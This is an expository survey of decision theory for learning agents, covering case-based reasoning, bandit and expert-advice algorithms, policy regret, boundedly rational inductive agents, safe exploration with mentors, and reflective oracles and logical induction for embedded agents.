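Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that similarity is more basic than probability. A patient who asks how often an operation succeeds wants to know how it went for patients like her, perhaps of the same age and sex. Someone must decide which patients count as similar, and too strict a standard will exclude everyone, because no two bodies are identical.

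This is a good argument that probabilities depend on judgements of similarity, but those judgements may depend on a model. The couple hiring a nanny consider the child's age and ignore the colour of the front door, presumably because they think age affects how well a nanny does. That is a belief about causes, even if it appears in the theory only as a number.

For any agent that maximises expected utility, Gilboa and Schmeidler construct a case-based agent that makes the same choices. Its memory holds one hypothetical case for each combination of a state and an action, recording what the action would yield in that state. The similarity between the present problem and each case is the probability of that case's state. A case-based agent can therefore have a complete probabilistic world model in its memory and similarity judgements. It lacks such a model only if its memory is limited to things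 that actually happened.

That limit can lead to silly choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a woman, Jane, who takes road A to the airport and learns on the way that road B is closed. She has never taken road B, so it scores zero, and she would take it next time if road A fell short of her aspiration level. They suggest she remember a hypothetical case in which she took road B and arrived late, but the theory doesn't explain how she should work out this counterfactual.

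An agent can also adjust its similarity judgements as it learns. *Perception of probabilities in situations of risk* (2010) studies people who judge stated probabilities by recalling similar cases, which can lead them to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. If they apply a stricter standard of similarity as their memory grows, they learn the true values. Otherwise, the bias remains however much data they collect. In *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020) describe an agent that weighs both general theories about how its data arise and similar past cases.

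In Q-learning, the definition of a state mostly determines which moments count as similar. The agent treats two moments as identical if they are in the same state, and keeps separate entries for them otherwise. If a designer leaves the weather out of a delivery robot's states, the robot will treat wet and dry roads as alike and learn one value for driving fast, averaged over both.

An agent may have only a table of past scores, but an overseer may have needed a world model to produce them. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of each action. The agent's behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who looks in the opaque box before scoring each action scores actions differently from one who infers the box's contents from the action.

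## Testing hypotheses by acting on them

A Q-learner keeps a score for each action. An agent can instead keep a score for each of several advisers, such as people, programs or rules of thumb, and learn whose advice to take. It doesn't need a model of how the world works, because it judges the advisers only by their results.

### Learning from expert advice

The simplest version is prediction with expert advice. In each of T rounds, the agent follows one of N experts, and each expert's advice earns a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assumes no probabilities for these rewards, and an adversary may have chosen them to make learning as hard as possible. The agent therefore can't count on any particular total. It tries to do nearly as well as the expert that turns out to have been best:

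regret = total reward of the best single expert − the agent's total reward

With full feedback, the agent learns after each round what every expert earned. An algorithm called Hedge then picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to e^(η × the expert's total reward so far), where η determines how strongly it favours the leaders. If η is 0.5 and one of two experts is ahead by 4, the agent follows the leader 88 per cent of the time. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves that with a suitable η, Hedge's expected regret is at most √(2T ln N). No method can do much better, because if fair coins decide every reward, any method earns T/2 on average, but when T and N are large, the luckiest expert will finish about √(½ T ln N) ahead of that.

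With bandit feedback, the agent learns only the reward of the option it took. It can still estimate the rewards of the others if it chooses at random and knows its own probabilities. The EXP3 algorithm does this with losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. If it takes an option that it had a 0.1 probability of choosing, and the loss is 0.5, it records a loss of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for that option and 0 for all the others. These estimates can be far off in any one round but are right on average, since 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Over T rounds with N options, EXP3's expected regret is at most √(2TN ln N), and no method can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(TN).

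| | Upper bound on regret | With 10 options and 10,000 rounds | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback (Hedge) | √(2T ln N) | 215 | 0.021 |
| Bandit feedback (EXP3) | √(2TN ln N) | 679 | 0.068 |

Bandit feedback adds less regret when many experts recommend the same few actions, because the reward for an action is then evidence about every expert who recommended it. The EXP4 algorithm uses this evidence, and its regret over T rounds with N experts and K actions is at most √(2TK ln N). For the 1,024 policies with two actions and ten observations, that is about 527 over 10,000 rounds. If EXP3 treated each policy as a separate option, its bound would be nearly 12,000, which is uninformative because regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000.

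All these agents use probabilities to randomize their own choices but not to model the world. They need to know what each option would have earned, and they learn this from the world after they act.

### When the environment reacts to the learner

If all the rewards are fixed in advance, it is clear what the agent would have earned by taking another action. If the environment reacts to the agent, a different action would also have changed later rewards, and the usual definition of regret ignores this. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this definition compares the agent with a player who secretly takes a different sequence of actions while the environment still reacts to the agent's.

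An agent can exploit this definition. Suppose one action reduces the reward for every action in the next round to zero. An agent that always takes this action is, as Arora and colleagues put it, "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". It still has almost no regret, because the definition scores its alternatives as earning nothing too.

They propose policy regret, which compares the agent with one that took the same action y from the start and faced the environment's reactions to that. Write r for the reward in round t as a function of all the actions so far, and x for the agent's actual actions:

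Ordinary regret: Σ r(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − Σ r(x₁, …, xₜ)

Policy regret: Σ r(y, …, y) − Σ r(x₁, …, xₜ)

In both cases, y is the fixed action that makes the first sum largest.

Arora and colleagues first proved that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T. Any learner has some action that it takes in the first round with a probability p above zero. An environment can give a reward of 0 in every round if the learner starts with that action, and 1 in every round otherwise. The learner's expected policy regret is then about pT, and nothing it learns later can reduce this. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all actions give the same reward from the second round on.

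The agent can do better if the environment responds only to the agent's last m actions. It can then repeat each action for a block of rounds and treat the block's average reward as a single result. Actions taken before a block affect only its first m rounds, so longer blocks give more accurate results but leave the agent with fewer of them. With the best block length, an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T has policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a policy regret of 10,000, compared with an ordinary regret of 1,000.

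*Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) shows that this rate is close to the best possible even when the only effect of past actions is a penalty for switching from the previous one. With full feedback, the same penalty leaves the rate at √(T log N), so the extra regret comes from combining the penalty with not seeing the rewards of the other actions. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) has since improved the bandit guarantee slightly, to the order of (T / log T)^(2/3).

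*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to games with several steps, against an opponent that adapts to the learner's whole policy. Even if the opponent has a short memory and never changes how it responds, regret may grow with the number of policies available to the learner. With two actions, ten states and five steps, the learner has 2⁵⁰ possible policies, or about 10¹⁵. If the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, the learner can achieve regret of order √T without this dependence on the number of policies.

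In Newcomb's problem, minimising ordinary regret can mean earning as little as possible. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give a version in which an agent that takes one box with probability p gets 1/4 + p/2 for one box and p/4 more for both:

| | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box pays | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both boxes pay | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
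| The agent earns, on average | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box earns the most, because the predictor expects this and fills the opaque box. It also has the most regret, because once that box is filled, taking both would have earned more. Policy regret avoids this by comparing the agent's earnings with what it would have earned under a different policy from the start, including how the predictions would have changed. Oesterheld and colleagues instead developed a theory that doesn't depend on what untaken actions would have earned.

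### Promises instead of counterfactuals

The theory describes a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. For each problem, it picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. In this setting, the options it doesn't pick have no reward, known or unknown.

The theory also doesn't assume logical omniscience, which is knowledge of every relevant logical and mathematical truth. Suppose an agent can choose either a sure reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard Bayesian theory, the agent should work out the digit and choose accordingly, but probably no real computer can do this. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, the sensible choice is 0.6.

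In other problems, logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent has two options:

- a₀ pays 1/2.
- a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem, and 0 if it chooses a₁.

Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows every logical truth and always takes the better option. If it chooses a₀, it knows that a₁ is worth 1, so it should choose a₁. If it chooses a₁, it knows that a₁ is worth 0, so it should choose a₀. Either choice contradicts the assumption that it takes the better option, so no such agent can exist.

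A deterministic agent can't keep its regret low here either. Whichever option it takes, the other would have given a reward 1/2 higher, and over many rounds its regret against the best fixed option is at least 1/4 per round. An agent can do better by making random choices that the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can almost always do this in practice, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to require it.

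In each round, a BRIA chooses an option and estimates the reward e it will get. A hypothesis likewise consists of a recommended option and a promised reward h. The designer decides which hypotheses the agent considers, such as all programs that run within a certain time. The agent must satisfy two requirements.

**No overestimation.** On average, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards in the long run:

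(1/T) × Σ (eₜ − rₜ) ≤ 0 in the limit, as T grows

**Coverage.** A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. If this happens only finitely often, the agent doesn't have to do anything about it. Otherwise the agent needs a set M of test rounds, in which it took the option that the hypothesis recommended, and the tests must show that the hypothesis breaks its promises. Its record after T rounds is

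record = Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the rounds in M up to T

and this must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent.

Neither requirement achieves much by itself. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses. If it always estimates 1 instead, no hypothesis can promise more, so it never has to test one. An agent that meets both requirements has to estimate at least as much as every hypothesis that reliably delivers the reward it promises, and then earn what it estimates.

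A simpler rule would be to follow whichever hypothesis has earned the most in its tests. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can fail if the agent tests hypotheses on different problems. Suppose the agent receives whatever number it picks, and its options alternate between {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}. One hypothesis always recommends the larger number. The other recommends the smallest number above 1/2, or the larger number if neither is above 1/2. If the agent tests the first only on the low pair and the second only on the high pair, they earn 0.4 and 0.6, so the second looks better. But following the first in every round would earn 0.65 on average, and following the second only 0.5. Promises solve this problem because the agent compares what each hypothesis earns in a round with what it promised for that round. The first hypothesis can promise 0.9 on the high pair, so the agent has to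 test it there or estimate at least 0.9 itself.

### Digits of π and the adversarial offer

To see how the requirements work together, suppose that in each round t the agent chooses between a payoff equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and a sure payoff x that changes from round to round.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payoff and promises exactly x. It keeps its promise every time, so its record is always 0 and can't fall to minus infinity. It can therefore outpromise the agent only finitely often, so the agent's estimate is eventually always at least x.
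2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis earn about 0.5 on average, and the record rises. The agent's estimate is therefore eventually always at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and any other promise below 1/2.
3. In the long run, then, the agent estimates at least x or 1/2, whichever is larger. Since it doesn't overestimate, it must also earn that much on average.
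4. It can do so only by taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure payoff when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent eventually averages 0.65 per round, compared with 0.55 from always taking the sure payoff and 0.5 from always taking the digit. The agent has learned to treat the digit like a coin toss, even though each digit has a fixed value. This doesn't help it decide how to bet on the first day.

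The same reasoning solves the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The hypothesis "take a₀ and get 1/2" is always correct when tested, so the agent eventually estimates at least 1/2 and must receive that much reward on average. Since a₁ yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, the share of rounds in which the agent takes a₀ approaches 100 per cent. When the agent takes a₀, a₁ would have yielded 1, but this doesn't affect the agent's choices because no test could reveal it.

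### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that meets both requirements by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis starts with a wealth of 0.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
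4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. For example, hypothesis number i might get 1 / (n × i²) in round n.

The total allowance each hypothesis receives must grow without limit over time, but the combined amount the agent hands out to all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds so far, must approach zero.

The second condition limits overestimation. No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so the winning bids can't total more than the rewards and allowances combined. The agent's estimates are the winning bids, so its total overestimation is at most the total allowance. In the example above, this is about 24 after a million rounds, or about 0.00002 per round.

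The first condition ensures coverage. If a hypothesis stopped winning, its allowance would eventually give it enough wealth to bid its full promise, and it would win the next time it outpromised the agent. A hypothesis that outpromises the agent infinitely often therefore wins infinitely often. Whenever it outpromises the agent, its wealth is less than its promise, which is at most 1. Since its total allowance grows without limit, it must have lost all but a small part of that allowance in its tests, so its record goes to minus infinity.

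The agent needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes time of the order of g(t) in round t, the auction can run in time of the order of g(t) × q(t), where q must grow without limit but can do so extremely slowly. The agent achieves this by introducing hypotheses a few at a time. Time of the order of g(t) is not enough, except in trivial cases, because some hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. That hypothesis would keep promising more than the agent does, but the agent would never test it.

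The allowance strongly affects how long the agent takes to notice a good hypothesis. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list reliably delivers 0.4, and the tenth would reliably deliver 0.5. The tenth needs more than 0.4 in wealth to win its first auction. With the allowance above, saving that much takes more than 10¹⁷ rounds. With an allowance of 1 / (√n × i²), which also meets both conditions, it takes only about 430. But this allowance raises the limit on overestimation after a million rounds to about 0.003 per round, more than a hundred times as high.

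### What the agent can count on earning

The arguments about the sure payoff and the digits of π both generalise. Suppose that in every round some option pays at least L whenever the agent takes it, where L may vary from round to round, and that a hypothesis can quickly identify this option and calculate L. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of L. So nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that can always safely walk away.

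A similar result holds for lotteries. If some option pays out at random with mean μ, and a hypothesis can quickly identify the option and calculate μ, the agent earns at least μ on average in the long run. The result also covers pseudorandom payoffs, which come from a fixed calculation but look random to the agent. Payoffs count as pseudorandom if no rule the agent has time to compute can pick out in advance an endless series of rounds whose average payoff differs from μ. The agent thus comes to value lotteries at their expected reward, although neither requirement is stated in terms of probabilities.

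In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box always yields the million, so the agent learns to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues note that BRIAs generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends in such cases, although they don't calculate conditional probabilities. The guarantee holds only if the predictor foresees each actual choice, including choices made as tests. If the predictor knows only how often the agent takes one box, as in the problem that misled Q-learners, taking one box doesn't guarantee any particular payoff, so this theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

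### Two learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma

When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment. In the long run, each earns at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a single action whatever the other does. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a "folk theorem", named after a family of results about repeated games. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs on average, some pair of BRIAs will settle on a pattern as close to it as desired.

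In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the maximin payoff is 1. The theorem therefore allows two BRIAs to cooperate nearly all the time. The proof builds them roughly as follows:

1. Both agents always estimate 1.5. They cooperate in most rounds and earn 2, so they don't overestimate.
2. In occasional rounds, which the two agents select together at random, one of them tests hypotheses that promise more than 1.5. In those rounds, the other agent defects.
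3. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 therefore gets only 1 in each test. Its record falls by 2 each time, so the agent can go on rejecting it.

This differs from ordinary cooperation in repeated games, where players cooperate because they fear later punishment. A BRIA considers only the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast BRIAs with learners that minimise regret, which must end up defecting.

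The theorem shows that cooperation is consistent with the two requirements, but not that learners will cooperate. It also allows a pair that defects in 99 per cent of rounds and cooperates in the rest, since each then earns slightly more than 1. The cooperative pair also depends on a convenient choice of tests. If an agent tested defection while the other was cooperating, it would get the promised 3. The coverage requirement lets the agent decide which rounds count as tests, so it could leave that round out.

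Agents with a probabilistic world model may also be able to cooperate in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such agents can reason about others that run a similar algorithm, which lets them cooperate in ways that agents treating themselves as separate from the world can't.

### Plans with more than one step

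A BRIA learns to get the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. It might therefore learn to take a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.5, even if this leaves it with only bad options in the next round. Q-learning doesn't have this limitation, because its scores include later rewards.

*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a post based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, considers how to extend the auction to longer plans. If hypotheses bid for one action at a time, a rival can ruin a plan halfway through by bidding slightly more. A natural remedy is to let a hypothesis buy a whole series of actions together with the reward at the end. The designer then has to decide whether the owner must sell the rest of the plan to anyone who offers more than the owner paid.

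If owners can refuse to sell, a hypothesis that is rich at the start can buy long stretches cheaply and use the steady income to keep its rivals out. If they must sell, rivals can wait and buy only the plans that are going well. In the post's example, a plan leads to a coin toss on the second day and pays 15 for heads or 5 for tails on the third. It is worth 10 on average, so a sensible hypothesis should pay up to 10 for it. But if the coin lands heads, a "hyena" can buy the plan for slightly more than 10 and collect the 15. If it lands tails, the hyena doesn't bid and the original owner gets 5. The owner now averages about 7.5 and won't pay more than that for the plan, so the agent may choose another action worth only 8.

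Separate bids for heads and for tails could protect the sensible hypothesis, but it would then have to track details that don't affect whether the plan is worth starting. The post suggests that a separate prediction market could supply this information, but warns that connecting the two markets too closely could bring back an old problem, in which agents explore too little because they don't observe what untaken actions would have done.

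### Tests that the agent can't survive

Coverage can require an agent to repeat a dangerous test forever. Consider the hypothesis "press the red button and get 1". Unless the agent's estimate eventually stays at 1, this hypothesis outpromises it infinitely often. The agent can then reject the hypothesis only if its record goes to minus infinity, and each test lowers the record by at most 1, so no finite number of tests is enough. The tests do become rarer. If the agent can reliably earn 0.5 in another way, and the button hypothesis is first on the list with the allowance of 1 / (n × i²), the agent presses the button at most 28 times in the first million rounds. The agent loses little reward from these presses if the button just gives 0, but if the button destroys the agent, a single test is enough to do so.

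*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result about reinforcement learners that eventually act optimally, from wherever they are, in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If no course of action gives it nearly perfect rewards forever, with probability 1 it will either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent that can act freely in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself. The theorem doesn't apply directly to BRIAs, which don't have to be optimal in this sense, but the coverage requirement similarly requires them to keep testing forever.

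Algorithms that minimise regret have the same weakness. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most regret guarantees assume the agent can recover from any mistake. In their model, the reward for each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances instead of their sum. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding it for 10,000 rounds.

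Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, such an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, their algorithm does almost as well as the mentor over a long enough period, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often.

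*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) continues this work. Its agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and acts by itself in situations close to ones it has already asked about. This lets it learn about dangerous actions without trying them, but only if it can judge which situations are similar enough for the mentor's earlier answers to apply.

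## What an embedded agent can afford to ask

An agent that is part of its world has to appear in its own model of that world. A complete model would therefore contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. Wentworth, who argued that an agent's map must be causal, thinks the agent can cope by evaluating the model lazily, working out each part only when a query needs it. In the same way, someone drawing a street map that includes a noticeboard with the same map on it can write "this map" there instead of drawing it again.

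Wentworth is then interested in which queries such an agent can answer, even in principle, and how fast. He expects the agent can efficiently answer many queries about which option is best, but doesn't know how to set them up so that the procedure is correct and always finishes. The agent could avoid modelling its own workings by treating itself as a black box. It would still need to know how it responds to each input, and it couldn't use new evidence about its insides, such as a brain scan.

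### Counting the questions

A modal UDT agent with m actions and n outcomes asks up to m × n questions. A few of these questions are easy to eliminate. The agent in *From halting oracles to modal logic* has two actions and can get either 10 or 5. It asks only whether each action provably yields 10, and takes a default action if neither does.

When there are more outcomes, the agent can avoid more questions by asking whether an action provably yields *at least* u. This reduction follows simply from the order of the outcomes and is not a published theorem. If PA proves that an action yields at least 12, it also proves that the action yields at least 11. The answers therefore change only once along the scale, and the agent can find that point by binary search in about log₂ n questions per action. *A closer look at modal bargaining agents* includes an untested suggestion for a modal agent that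 uses questions of this "at least" form.

Suppose there are four actions and 16 outcomes, worth 0 to 15, and the best that PA can prove about the first action is that it yields at least 9. The agent asks:

1. At least 8? Yes.
2. At least 12? No.
3. At least 10? No.
4. At least 9? Yes.

It needs 4 × 4 = 16 questions for all four actions. An agent that asks about exact outcomes, starting with the best, needs up to 4 × 16 = 64, but at most 16 if some action provably yields one of the best four outcomes.

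Binary search doesn't bring back the danger of spurious proofs. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, every answer about that action would be yes, so its score would be 15. The agent would then take an action with a score of 15, and if PA is sound, that action yields 15.

The agent can reduce the count further by asking whether any action in a set provably yields at least u, which a halting oracle can also answer. Four questions are enough to find the highest utility that PA can prove some action guarantees, and two more are enough to identify such an action, for a total of six. For 1,024 policies and 16 outcomes, the agent needs 4 + 10 = 14 questions instead of up to 16,384. But the first of these 14 questions covers all 1,024 policies at once, so the number of questions means little unless they are about equally hard.

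### Paying for each answer

One proposal for studying bounded agents is to subtract one unit of utility for every call to the oracle. In the example with four actions, an agent that asked 16 questions would lose more utility than the best outcome provides.

The agent then has to decide which answers are worth getting. Suppose it knows that one action yields 10, and that by giving up 1 unit of payoff it can find out whether another action yields 15 or 0.

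| | Other action yields 15 | Other action yields 0 | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Ask, then choose | 14 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Take the other action without asking | 15 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent using maximin takes the 10, and one using minimax regret buys the answer. An agent that maximises expected utility buys it if the probability of the good result is between 0.2 and 0.9. So an agent that chooses actions without probabilities may still want a probability when it decides whether to ask a question.

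The penalty also makes the agent's payoff depend on how it decides, not just on what it does. Under the proposal, the agent would keep its proofs simple by proving things only about the utility of its action before the penalty is subtracted.

### How hard the questions are

A computer can confirm that a sentence is provable in PA by finding a proof. But no program can always recognise that a sentence is unprovable, and a search for a proof that doesn't exist may go on forever. Modal UDT's first question is whether some action provably yields the best outcome. In most problems the answer is no, so without an oracle the agent would never reach its second question.

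The modal versions of these questions are easier because a program can decide whether GL proves a given formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that a program can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. Many complexity theorists believe that some of these problems take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

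*On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (Pakhomov, 2013) reports that GL is just as hard when formulas contain only one variable, but that formulas with no variables take only polynomial time. A single chain of worlds is enough to test a formula without variables, while a program may have to consider many branching arrangements of worlds to test one that has them. But *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) proves that IL, an extension of GL that also describes when one theory can interpret another, remains hard even without variables.

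A modal agent facing a fully specified problem has an easier task. With four actions, 16 outcomes and payoffs that depend only on the action, its table of truth values stops changing by world 64. The table covers 64 implications at each of 65 worlds, so it has 4,160 entries, which a computer can fill in almost instantly. Two members of Barasz's team wrote a program that used this approach to check the results about modal agents.

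Someone has to describe the world in modal formulas first, however, and no program can do this for every universe program.

### Cutting the search short

An agent without an oracle can stop after checking every possible proof up to some length, but every 10 bits added to that length multiply the time needed by about 1,000. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 80,000 years. A cleverer method may find a proof much sooner, but it still has to rule out every candidate before it can answer that no proof of that length exists.

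A limit on proof length also means that the agent can get a "no" for a low bound and a "yes" for a higher one. Suppose the limit is 1,000 symbols, and the agent could prove in 990 symbols that an action yields at least 12. Proving that it yields at least 8 might take the same proof plus a final line, for a total of 1,010 symbols. A binary search that starts by asking about 8 would then get a "no" and never ask about 12. The agent can avoid this mistake by also accepting a proof of any higher bound as a "yes".

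It isn't obvious that arguments based on Löb's theorem still work for an agent with a limit, because the theorem says nothing about the length of the proof. Logicians knew of versions for bounded proofs, and Barasz and colleagues relied on them to say that their results carry over to programs that always finish. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version designed for such programs. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose PA proves, for all large enough k:

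if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)

Then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough compared with log k, which is roughly the number of symbols needed to write k.

For example, suppose two FairBots each cooperate exactly when they find a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate. Let p(k) be the statement that both cooperate. If p(k) has a short enough proof, both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate, so the theorem applies, and the two cooperate whenever k is above the threshold. The length of their proof grows only about as fast as log k, much more slowly than the limit itself. Checking every string up to that limit may still take far too long, and Barasz and colleagues warn that even the finite versions of their agents might need intractably long computations.

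The bounded theorem preserves the bad results as well as the good ones. The agent in the five-and-ten problem still finds its spurious proof and takes the 5 once its limit is above some threshold. A short limit might protect it, but might also prevent it from finding proofs that aren't spurious.

No limit is right for every problem. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program for N steps and leaves the opaque box empty if the program hasn't finished. If N is about 10³⁰ and has no pattern that allows a shorter description, the predictor's code needs about 100 bits to specify N. Any proof about this universe must include that code, so the proof is at least about 100 bits long. An agent that tries every shorter string first will use more than N steps before it reaches the proof, so the predictor will leave the box empty.

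The agent can succeed if N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of powers of ten. It then needs to prove that it will finish in time, so its program has to track its own running time. An agent with a halting oracle has less trouble, because the oracle answers instantly and the agent's program is short.

### Queries that depend on their own answers

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. Whatever they choose, one of them would lose, and that player would foresee this and switch. So two such programs can't exist. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

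Randomising stops this regress and takes little computation. The "ε-grounded" FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program and copies the result. If ε is 0.1 and two of these programs play each other, each simulation is ten programs deep on average before one of them cooperates outright. All the others then copy it, so both players cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and a FairBot that searches for proofs also cooperate with each other.

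Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use randomness to get consistent answers to a much wider range of self-referential questions. The agent gives the oracle a program M and a number p, and asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. M may flip coins and consult the same oracle. For programs that always return 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
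- If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can query the oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.5, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If that probability were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would never return 1. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, with the oracle answering yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows the rules for every such program at once.

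An agent can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with one question. Rescale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

½ × (utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1)

E's probability is above 0.5 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is. Suppose action 0 yields $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 yields $15, with a utility of 0.75. The probability is then ½ × (0.75 − 1 + 1) = 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20. With four actions, the agent needs three comparisons, however many outcomes there are.

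The low count depends on a probabilistic world model. To write E, someone has to supply a program that simulates what each action would cause, including any uncertainty about the world. Fallenstein and colleagues assume such a program and use it to implement causal decision theory. The oracle lets the agent evaluate a world that contains other agents like itself, but it doesn't define the counterfactuals.

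When several of these agents play a game, they always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time. In a prisoner's dilemma, each defects, even against an exact copy, whereas two FairBots cooperate. If a game has several equilibria, which one they play depends on which oracle they use.

No ordinary program can act as a complete reflective oracle, but a limited one is enough for a small world. Suppose a finite set of programs queries the oracle only about programs in that set, and each program makes a limited number of queries. Fallenstein and colleagues turn this case into a game whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers. Ten queries about programs that each consult the oracle at most five times would require a game with 10 × (2 × 5 + 1) = 110 players. A computer can find an equilibrium,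 though this may take a long time in a large game.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to study agents that have to learn about each other. For any game that a computer can run, it constructs a class of strategies such that the players' beliefs don't rule out the strategies the others use. Some of these strategies approach a Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know the game at first. The strategies are "limit-computable", meaning a program can approximate them more and more closely but can't compute how close it is.

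### Probabilities for logical statements

An agent can do without an oracle if it accepts estimates, such as the probabilities that logical induction gives to mathematical sentences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Logical Induction* and gave an algorithm for it. They treat each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so at a probability of 50 per cent, traders can buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

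An algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no efficient (polynomial-time) trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. This rules out many foolish beliefs. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each one about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7, because a trader could profit by betting on sevens if the inductor kept pricing them well below that.

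The inductor can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. One example is "today's probability for this sentence is below 50 per cent", which is true if the probability is below 50 per cent and false otherwise. When the inductor is given a new sentence of this kind each day, its probabilities approach 50 per cent, staying so close to it that traders can't exploit them. A reflective oracle instead avoids the paradox by answering at random.

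These answers are computable but hard to use for making decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. Its guarantees concern the long run, so they don't help much with a single decision.

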